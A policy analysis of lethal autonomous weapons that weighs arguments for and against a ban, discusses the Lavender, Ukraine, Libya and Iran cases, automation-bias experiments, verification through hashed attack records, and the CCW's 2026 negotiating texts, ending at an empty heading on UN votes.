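The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots may one day obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law and block any that broke it. The governor would not have to be perfect, only better at following the law than frightened and exhausted people are.

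Heyns wanted a moratorium on these weapons, but he also set out much of the case for them. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. They do not rape, and they would not torture unless programmed to. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot to save his own life, while a robot could move closer and fire only after the stranger had fired at it. Some lawyers argue that if such machines proved better at obeying the law, armies might have a duty to use them.

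This is the most serious argument against a ban, because if Arkin is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Its weakness is that it compares a robot with an unaided soldier. Asaro replies that if software can tell civilians from combatants better than people do, it could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that soldiers alone wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 civilians they encounter, the software alone attacks 5, and soldiers advised by the software attack 2. An army that cares about civilians should then keep soldiers making the decision, with the software's advice. The combination could turn out worse if people simply approve whatever the software proposes. But for Arkin's argument to work, the machine must do better than the combination, not just better than soldiers alone.

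An operator far from the fighting also has less to fear, so remote control removes some of the panic while leaving the decision to kill to a person.

Some atrocities come from fear or anger, but officials and soldiers have also killed large numbers of people calmly, under orders and as a matter of routine. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons would amplify the effects of authorisation and routine, and would dehumanise those who use them as well as those they kill. It also argues that the case for more humane machines too often rests on an idealised picture of them. A machine that feels no anger also feels no pity, and a robot programmed to fire on a crowd would do so even where some soldiers would refuse.

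### When people are too slow or out of reach

Militaries want autonomy partly because some attacks leave too little time for human approval. A missile detected 20 kilometres from a ship and flying at 700 metres a second arrives in under 30 seconds. If several arrive together, an operator who had to approve each shot would probably lose the ship.

This argument is decisive for missile defence, but it is a stronger reason to make an exception than to reject a line altogether. Guns that defend ships fire at objects, usually from a fixed mounting and within tight limits, and most of the proposed lines allow them. Keeping the exception small is difficult. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defensive systems can also fire back at the source of an attack, where there may be people. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that air combat would also become too fast for human decisions, and that once one country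 had aircraft that needed no human approval, every other country would have a strong incentive to get them.

Jamming gives armies another reason to want autonomy. Sparrow notes that if a whole force of drones depends on radio links to its operators, a successful attack on those links could disable all of it. An army that forbids its drones to select targets on their own therefore makes it easier for the enemy to defend against them.

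This has been a practical problem in Ukraine, but there are partial remedies. The operator can mark a target before the link fails and let the drone's seeker follow it. A drone that has lost contact can fly home or crash in an empty field. Altmann and Sauer mention communication links that pass from one machine to the next along a line of sight and need not reveal where the drone is. These measures cost money and will sometimes fail, so a ban has a real military disadvantage. An army can most easily justify letting a drone without a link choose its own target when only enemy radars or missiles are within range, while jamming is a weak reason to let it search a village.

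### Is existing law enough?

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States oppose a new binding treaty, saying existing law is sufficient. By this reasoning, the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that a weapon can't direct at a military target. A new ban would add nothing for weapons that fail this test and would take lawful weapons away from armies that could use them responsibly.

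At the September 2026 preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, Russia's delegate defended this position by saying that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, according to the machine-generated United Nations transcript. Like Arkin, he also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. He accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. Under that arrangement, an army could hardly break the rule, because its own side would decide what the rule requires. The American delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice.

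Statements at the same meeting gave reason to doubt that the law is clear enough. The American delegate said the Group of Governmental Experts had run out of time to agree on how the existing rules apply to these weapons and on when an army must review a modified one. Brazil complained that the group's final report did not properly recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria feared that each government would adopt its own interpretation. These look like real disagreements about what the law requires, although a state may have tactical reasons for refusing to restate a rule it accepts.

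Even perfectly clear law would address only some of the objections. The law of armed conflict governs how people fight, so it doesn't forbid a weapon for making a crisis more dangerous. It also doesn't include the rule Asaro wants, that a person must consider each death. Cuba and Panama regretted that the experts' report left out ethical considerations. A state that thinks existing law is enough therefore has to reject these objections on their merits.

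### What better machines would change

Some objections would disappear if engineers solved particular problems. A seeker that could reliably recognise a civilian, a wounded soldier or a raised hand would meet most of the worries about distinction. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons rested on an objection of this kind, since the company offered to help make such weapons more reliable. A government concerned only with reliability should prefer a temporary ban, or a test that weapons must pass, to a permanent ban.

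Better machines would only partly solve the problem of proportionality. Software might predict civilian deaths more accurately than any officer, but no sensor can measure how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify. A person has to make that judgement and answer for it, even if a machine then applies it.

Asaro's objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, so it would remain however good they became. Sparrow's would grow stronger as machines improved, since he worries most about machines clever enough to form their own aims. More capable weapons could also make an arms race worse, because a faster and more accurate swarm is more effective in a first strike. More reliable software, however, should cause fewer accidental battles.

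Technical progress could also weaken the case for autonomy. Radio links that an enemy could not jam would remove one of the main reasons to let a drone choose its own target. They would do little for a ship's crew with 30 seconds to stop an attack, because the crew is limited by how fast people can react.

### Which arguments apply to research?

The arguments from dignity and responsibility are objections to machines deciding to kill, and training a model to recognise riflemen in old footage kills nobody. They give a government a reason to forbid the use of a weapon that makes that decision, and perhaps its production, since an army that owns one may be tempted to use it. They give little reason to stop research on image recognition. Asaro would prefer research money to go to tools that help people make better decisions, but that is a choice about funding rather than a ban.

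The legal arguments depend on research. Before an army can limit a weapon to situations where it is predictable, someone has to find out which situations those are. Simpson and Müller conclude that governments must regulate the design and manufacture of robots, much as they license drugs, and licensing requires trials. Arkin's claim depends even more on research, because a ban on studying his ethical governor would keep anyone from learning whether it saves lives. But testing the governor also improves the weapon, so a government that paid for the trials might find it harder to give the weapon up.

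In his report, Heyns called the free pursuit of science "a powerful disincentive to regulate research and development", but he warned that "technology creep" could bring about a dangerous situation almost unnoticed. India told the September meeting that no future rules should impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology.

Only the argument about stability gives a strong reason to restrain research itself. Altmann and Sauer describe rivals reacting to each other's progress, and to guesses about it, long before either has a finished weapon. They warn that by the time there is something to ban, the race may have gone too far for a preventive agreement. But they also say that countless university laboratories and companies are doing the relevant work, much of it for civilian customers, and that there are few points at which a government could control it. The fear of an arms race is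 therefore the best reason to act early, but if their account of the technology is right, acting early would be very hard.

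## Can anyone tell whether a human decided?

Most of the proposed lines depend on what a person knew and did before a weapon struck, and outsiders can rarely find that out. In the best-known cases, from Gaza, Ukraine, Libya and Iran, public evidence doesn't settle how much of the decision a human made. Engineers could build weapons that record who gave an order and when, but those records would not show how carefully the person had thought about it, or whether the weapon could have attacked without the order.

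### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call described Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Yuval Abraham, the journalist, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. Cuadernos de Beauchef (2024), a Chilean journal that published an authorised Spanish edition of the article, notes that he identified each of them only by an initial.

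Longreads (2024) quotes the central passage, which claims that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm it was a man. The article also put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names in an hour. About 18 would be wrong, and the check would catch only the women among them.

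The Israeli army, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds them partly consistent. The army does not appear to deny that it used digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It described what its rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both could be accurate. But the accounts conflict over whether the software itself picked out suspects.

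Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the early reports of 20-second reviews "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required. If so, humans did make a decision, but the important one may have been to set a general threshold that affected thousands of people.

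It is therefore fairly certain that the army had a tool of this kind and that analysts used it. It is plausible that some reviews were very short, but the evidence for this is anonymous testimony, and nobody outside the army knows how common such reviews were. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

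Even a conscientious analyst may find it hard to check a target independently. The Jerusalem Post's account of the Washington Post's investigation describes problems with slang in intercepted conversations. One person complained, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" An analyst who compares Lavender's suggestion with intercepts selected by other software is still relying partly on software to check the target.

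### Drones that lose contact

People approve Lavender's targets and pilots drop the bombs, so it is not an autonomous weapon. In Ukraine, the doubt is about the weapon itself. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so some drones carry "terminal guidance" software, which keeps following a vehicle the pilot has marked. Ukrainian companies openly advertise this feature.

A person has chosen the target in such an attack, but may not be able to stop the attack later. If the link fails 500 metres from the vehicle, a drone flying at 25 metres a second takes another 20 seconds to reach it, and nobody can stop the drone in that time if the crew climbs out to surrender.

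There is less public evidence about drones that choose targets for themselves. Stop Killer Robots says armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Most of what is known about Russia's V2U, one of the better-documented examples, comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can study the wreckage but also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Investigators can recover a camera, a processor and perhaps some code from a crashed drone. These parts may prove that it could select a target, but they probably won't show whether a pilot had marked one before the link failed.

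The dispute over Libya also comes from the difference between what a weapon can do and what it did. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting there a year earlier, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli attacked the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, among the weapons those forces used, and described it as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a link to its operator.

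The panel did not establish that anyone had used the drone's autonomous mode in those attacks, and it named no one whom the drone had killed, though some newspapers took its account to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator tells it to. The Libyan case is decent evidence that such a weapon reached a battlefield by 2020, but it does little to show that the weapon made a decision there.

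### Faster targeting in Iran

In 2026, American forces attacked thousands of targets in Iran in a short time. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report from March, say that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, 20 people using Maven in an American army unit had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

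If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target gets on average a hundredth of the staff time. That could be harmless if software now does the copying, searching and forwarding, but it could also mean that people check less. The published figures don't distinguish between the two, and a commander's approval would look the same in either case.

Stop Killer Robots notes that reports have linked American use of AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. But to blame the software for a particular death, an investigator would have to know what it recommended, what else the officers could see, and whether they would have attacked anyway.

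### Do people correct the machine?

A person who always accepts a machine's suggestion adds little to it. Psychologists use "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, faulty identification by Patriot air-defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved were accustomed to leaving the automatic settings on. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result.

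*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military version of the problem. It surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities.

Each person decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

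People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. They conclude that beginners tend to distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts are better balanced.

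Switching is a rough measure of bias, though, because people who switch after good advice are right to do so. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. People who know they are guessing have good reason to listen to almost any adviser who claims to be better. The results are better evidence of when people defer to a machine than of when they defer too much.

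Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they also counted mistakes in the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, and in cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer.

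| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% of cases | 3.9% of cases |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 45.1% of cases | 44.4% of cases |
| Estimated chance of accepting the AI's advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often when its testing was complete as when it was not, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

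The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on human approval. Their training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course at one academy, and they took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and performance in practice.

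The experiment also made it easier for people to use their own judgment than much military work would. Participants answered before they saw the machine's answer, so they could compare the two, whereas an officer reviewing a list of suggested targets sees the machine's answer first. The machine's advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better targeting software may therefore make the remaining mistakes harder for reviewers to catch.

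The cadets' most common error was rejecting good advice, which they did about as often as the public did. A rule that requires a person to decide therefore doesn't ensure that the person decides well. For example, a soldier could overrule software that correctly identifies a vehicle as an ambulance, and kill the people inside.

### Sealing a record of each attack

A treaty could require armies to keep evidence that a person made the decision to attack. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describe how this might work. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban. They thought inspectors could almost never prove that a weapon's software lacked an autonomous mode, and that states would find such a search far too intrusive. They proposed instead to check, after a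 suspicious attack, whether someone had ordered it.

For each attack, the army would store what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. The record would also include codes for the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps held on physical keys required to operate the weapon.

The army would keep this record secret, but a device on the console would immediately calculate its hash. A hash is a short string that a computer derives from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because everyone would know how its hardware and software worked. It would store the hash together with the time of the command. If *R* is the record and *H* the hash function, the stored identifier is

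(*H*(*R*), *t*₁),

where *t*₁ is the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon would note the time of firing, *t*₂, and receive a copy of the identifier by radio. Inspectors from an international organisation would periodically collect the identifiers, which would tell them nothing about the attacks because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the record.

If someone later alleged that the weapon had acted alone, the organisation could ask the army for the record. The inspectors would calculate the hash of the file they received, *R*′, and check that

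*H*(*R*′) = *H*(*R*) and *t*₁ < *t*₂.

The first condition shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack, and the second shows that the command came before the shot. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the chance that an altered record would match by luck is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The scheme addresses the trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets, since the army reveals nothing about most attacks and only selected details about the few in dispute.

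*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), a follow-up written with Altmann, says that a treaty should verify human control of each attack rather than the absence of autonomous weapons. It also raises the possibility of random checks and routine visits to places where armies develop, test and store nearly autonomous weapons.

Random checks could be powerful. If inspectors examine *n* records chosen at random, and a fraction *f* of them lack a valid human command, the chance of finding at least one is

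1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 1% and *n* is 300, that probability is about 95%, whether the army made ten thousand attacks or a million. But this works only if the forbidden attacks were recorded, and an army that cheats would try not to record them.

Gubrud and Altmann called their design a sketch of "initial thinking", and much of it is still undeveloped. In 2026 Fujimoto and Benz were still recommending research into which data and logs states would agree to share.

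### What a sealed record would miss

Gubrud and Altmann seem to have had in mind aircraft that fire a missile and fly home, where inspectors can examine the second glass box. An explosive drone destroys its glass box when it attacks, so inspectors would have only the record from the console. An unregistered drone might not have used a console with a glass box. Inspectors could compare the number of drones an army had used up with the number of sealed records, but drones also crash, run out of power and get jammed. An army could hide many autonomous attacks among these losses.

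A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the device sealed it. If an operator approved everything, the record would show that a person pressed a button, but not whether that person had considered each decision.

Still, a good record could settle some open questions. If such a system had also covered the office where Lavender's users approved targets, an inquiry could measure whether reviews took 20 seconds or 20 minutes and see which documents an officer opened. A recording made only in the aircraft would show none of this, only a pilot deliberately bombing a house that other people had chosen.

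Gubrud and Altmann wanted a commander to not just press a button but have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". An operator might also have to make an unmistakable movement to start each attack, and a separate one beforehand to select the target if it was unclear which was meant. Taken literally, the information requirement would rule out much of what Maven does. Few modern armies could meet it, and a treaty with a weaker requirement would need another way to define how much machine help is too much.

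### One update away

Records of past attacks are weak evidence of what an army could do next. Gubrud and Altmann warned that turning a drone that needs human approval to attack into one that doesn't could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous modes for weapons officially under human control. This is the most severe form of the breakout problem, because the army doesn't have to build anything new.

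Permitted work can supply nearly everything required for the switch. Research on image recognition and terminal guidance makes it possible for a seeker to recognize a tank and follow it. Each time a pilot marks a target, the army gains another labelled image for training.

Engineers can also run the target-selection software silently while the pilot flies, and compare its choices with the pilot's. Makers of self-driving cars test software this way and call it shadow mode. If the software picked the same vehicle in 9,900 of 10,000 attacks, a general might be willing to let it choose alone, though the engineers would also have to examine the flights on which the pilot attacked nothing. Collecting this evidence would not break the rule. When war or worse jamming came, the army could install an update that removed the request for approval.

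### Should the line include development and testing?

Because of this danger, Gubrud and Altmann would ban developing and testing fully autonomous weapons as well as using them. They argue that powerful versions, especially swarms meant to destroy major weapons, would need extensive autonomous trials. Such trials would be difficult to hide. If they are right, a state that kept to the ban would have only an untested switch to full autonomy, and its commanders might not dare to use it.

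Shadow mode weakens this argument, because an army can learn much, though not all, of what it needs from flights that a person controls. A swarm whose members react to one another's attacks will behave differently from the same drones under separate pilots, so the case for banning trials is stronger for swarms than for single drones. Satellites can't show who is controlling a drone, so inspectors or informants would have to be on the spot.

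A ban on development and testing could hamper an army even if nobody could check it properly. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that punish violations and make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting them and refusing to take part. A defence ministry could not then openly advertise a contract for an autonomous mode, write it into doctrine or train units to use it. It could still work in secret, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme Biopreparat did for years, and an autonomous mode switched on in software would involve far fewer people. But the army would have to prepare for autonomous war without telling most of the officers who would fight it.

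Others may answer that states can respect a line at use without all this. Gubrud and Altmann themselves note that states regularly obey the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments that X-rays can't detect, and blinding lasers, though these bans include no means of checking compliance. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely partly on reports by governments and on a monitoring group run by campaigners. A commander who may face a court has a reason to keep a person in control, and sealed records would make it harder for him to lie about whether he did.

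These examples are less reassuring than they look, since few armies thought that dumdum bullets or blinding lasers would win a war. Gubrud and Altmann admit that some autonomous weapons could be very important militarily. Legal liability also works best against individual officers who break their own army's rules. If a government ordered the update for every drone at the front, its prosecutors would be unlikely to charge the commanders who installed it.

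If both sides fly similar drones and have done similar research, however, the side that breaks out first may lead only until the other sends out its own update. A surprise attack could do great damage in that time, but the prospect of a quick response gives each side some reason to hold back.

There is a reasonable case for extending the line to trials of weapons that select their own targets and to contracts for building them, even with imperfect checks. The fear of breakout is a poor reason to extend it to research in general, because ordinary piloted drones would still produce the images, tracking software and experience needed for it. States would have to give up all armed drones to remove the danger. Gubrud and Altmann thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since inspectors could usually see that a vehicle had no room for a crew. That was already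 a lot to ask in 2013, and neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army would accept it now.

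## What have states agreed to so far?

By late November 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with military AI. Governments had promised, in non-binding statements, to keep people in charge of nuclear launch and to use military AI responsibly. The CCW's parties agreed on a text about autonomous weapons in September, and in November they gave themselves two years to work out an "instrument" on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. None of these agreements forbids research.

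| Agreement | Who accepted it | Stage it touches | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper on nuclear weapons (2022) | United States, Britain, France | Use, including the information behind a launch decision | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | United States, China | Use | No |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | A majority of UN members, but not the United States or Russia | Use | No |
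| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nearly 60 states | Development, deployment and use | No |
| A Coruña declaration (2026) | 35 states | Testing and use | No |
| GGE report on autonomous weapons (September 2026) | The CCW's parties, by consensus | Use, with legal reviews beforehand | No, though parts restate law that already binds |
| Review Conference mandate (November 2026) | The CCW's parties, by consensus | Undecided | Undecided |

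### Nuclear launch

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, made a narrower statement when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

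The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise broader than the Lima statement. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Software that replaced Petrov and passed such warnings straight to the country's leaders would seem to break the 2022 promise. It would be compatible with the Lima statement, because a leader would still decide whether to fire back. But that leader might have only minutes to decide, and nobody would have checked the warning.

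The governments gave up little by making these promises. Leaders guard their authority over nuclear weapons closely, and a country with missiles on hidden submarines does not have to fire within minutes to be able to retaliate. The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch with Perimeter, but even that system reportedly left the last step to people, a small crew in a bunker who could order a launch if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

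A promise needs less checking when a state has little to gain by breaking it. In the earlier hypothetical arms control example, a state that gained 10 by cheating and lost 30 if caught would keep its word only if the chance of detection was at least 25%. If secretly automating nuclear launch is worth 0.5 to a government, the necessary chance falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 30), or about 1.6%. A drone that can keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link is worth far more to an army, so a promise to do without it needs much better checks.

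Neither nuclear statement limits research. Laboratories in all four countries may study, build and test software that detects missile launches, plans nuclear strikes or guides warheads. Even when such software is in use, the Lima statement restricts only its role in the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Most other states wanted more than this. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of AI in the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the American government had already promised human control twice. They probably objected less to human control than to letting states without nuclear weapons ask questions about command systems, which are among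 the most secret things a nuclear power has.

### Declarations on responsible use

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version repeated the 2022 promise about nuclear weapons almost word for word, but the version revised that November left it out. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. They agreed, among other things, that their armed forces should test AI systems rigorously, give each one a well-defined use, document its design so that defence staff can audit it, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

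A duty to document data and design affects engineers from the start of a project, so it reaches closer to research than most of the treaty proposals do. But the recommendations don't rule out any project. A government could follow all of them and still build the rifleman-hunting munition, provided it kept good records and tested the weapon well.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost support. Around 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, backed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The blueprint brought back the sentence on nuclear weapons. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them. The United States and China declined.

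The A Coruña declaration called for human responsibility over weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training, and some sharing of information about national oversight where security allowed. Armies that want reliable weapons already do much of this. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not. His explanation is less convincing because the declaration contained no restrictions that an adversary could exploit. The American refusal to sign seems to reflect a wider dislike of international rules on AI, since the previous administration had signed comparable texts.

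### From the December text to the September report

The GGE's text on autonomous weapons went through at least five versions in nine months. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, dates the final report's adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch puts it early on 5 September. The dates differ because he proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", a custom that lets diplomats work past a deadline without officially missing it.

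The information about September in the comparison below comes mainly from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, and from machine-generated United Nations transcripts, which are not official records.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Forbids using LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Restrictions on LAWS that cannot comply with IHL remain |
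| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" from these if the LAWS cannot comply with IHL | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions into account in "design, development, and use" | References to design and development removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with regard for ethics | Control and judgement remain; ethics removed |
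| Law that applies | International law, "in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Legal reviews | States should carry them out from the "study" of a weapon onwards | A paragraph on reviews remains |

The rules on use changed least. Most of them repeat existing law, so a government that accepts them gives up nothing it was entitled to do. The December text, for example, forbade armies to direct LAWS at civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon. Brazil holds that even the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit is existing law.

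The paragraph on manufacture was the clearest restriction on what states do before they use a weapon. It was modest, because a government could still have built and stored any weapon that had a lawful use. The chair deleted the paragraph but said it might become part of future negotiations.

Removing "design" and "development" leaves states' existing duties in place. Parties to Additional Protocol I, for example, must still review new weapons under Article 36. The removal matters more for a future treaty. If negotiators start from the September text, governments that want rules on development will have to persuade the others to restore those words. If they fail, the treaty could resemble China's 2018 proposal, which would have let armies build fully autonomous weapons but not use them.

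The surviving paragraph on legal reviews is therefore the main link to the earlier stages. The December text also asked states to review any update that significantly changed how a weapon identified or attacked targets. These reviews would have been useful for a seeker, whose software may change every few weeks in wartime, but the group ran out of time to agree on when they are necessary.

### What "human judgement and control" came to mean

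The December text listed ways to keep people in control. A human had to assess the legal obligations. Armies should limit the kinds of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.

Another measure would have limited LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) interprets this as restricting targets to objectives that are military by nature, and notes that the July draft no longer contained it. The same paper proposed a ban on targeting people, which the ICRC was still requesting in November.

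On 1 September Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged the group to keep the other measures and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In the transcripts, the chair and Türkiye later refer to "control and human judgment". On a strict reading, that phrase requires only the judgment to be human, and the control could come from limits in the weapon's own software. The word order may make no difference, since Human Rights Watch describes the adopted report as affirming the need for human control and judgment, but a government looking for a weaker duty could cite the strict reading.

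States also disagree about which law the human role is supposed to protect. Human Rights Watch reports that the group narrowed the text from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. The chair's summary to diplomats a few days later mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could also include some human rights law. Neither wording would cover a police force that used an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

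Human Rights Watch also regrets the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December text did not contain these terms, but the July draft did. The chair kept them in his version of 3 September, though he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed terms of IHL. That day Switzerland called his version the minimum needed to move forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". The group removed the terms within two days, and both countries joined the consensus.

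They may have given way because the text was not a treaty. France and Portugal had reminded the other delegations of this on 3 September, and Portugal said it allowed more flexibility. So the consensus shows what governments will tolerate in a report, but it is weaker evidence of what they would accept as law.

### A definition based on capability

In a statement on 4 September, the chair recorded the group's understanding of its definition of a LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not its primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered proposals to base the definition on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.

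A rule based on what a weapon can do avoids the problem that weakened the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on judging purpose. Outsiders can seldom tell what a weapons program is for, but they could at least test a captured drone to find out whether it can choose a target.

On the chair's reading, the explosive drone in the earlier example is a LAWS if its software can select a vehicle by itself, even if the crew always marks the target. A drone that needed a software update to do this would presumably become a LAWS only after the update. An army could therefore fly thousands of drones that don't meet the definition and keep the update ready on a server.

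The chair also explained the draft's phrase "specific group of targets" in much the same way as the Pentagon's directive does. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves. If they give the weapon only a category and it finds targets that fit it, the weapon is still a LAWS.

Some governments worried about how much this would exclude. In an undated United Nations transcript, a delegate who wanted a broad definition discusses concerns that the definition could be too narrow if it left out "fire-and-forget" systems, which guide themselves to a target after launch. Any special rules apply only to weapons within the definition, but including a weapon does not make it illegal, since the text forbids only some uses of LAWS.

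### Türkiye's reservations

Türkiye joined the consensus after stating how it understood the text. It sought to protect legitimate research and said that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. It added that the text created no new legal obligations, that "must" referred only to each state's existing duties, and that human judgement and control did not mean constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

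Türkiye's statement cannot settle what the report means for other states, but it described the text on research fairly accurately, since even the December version had not restricted research. Türkiye's refusal to share code and data is likely to cause more trouble later. Any system for checking what a seeker can do would need some access to its software or to the weapon itself, and Türkiye has already objected on record to sharing the software.

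### The votes in New York

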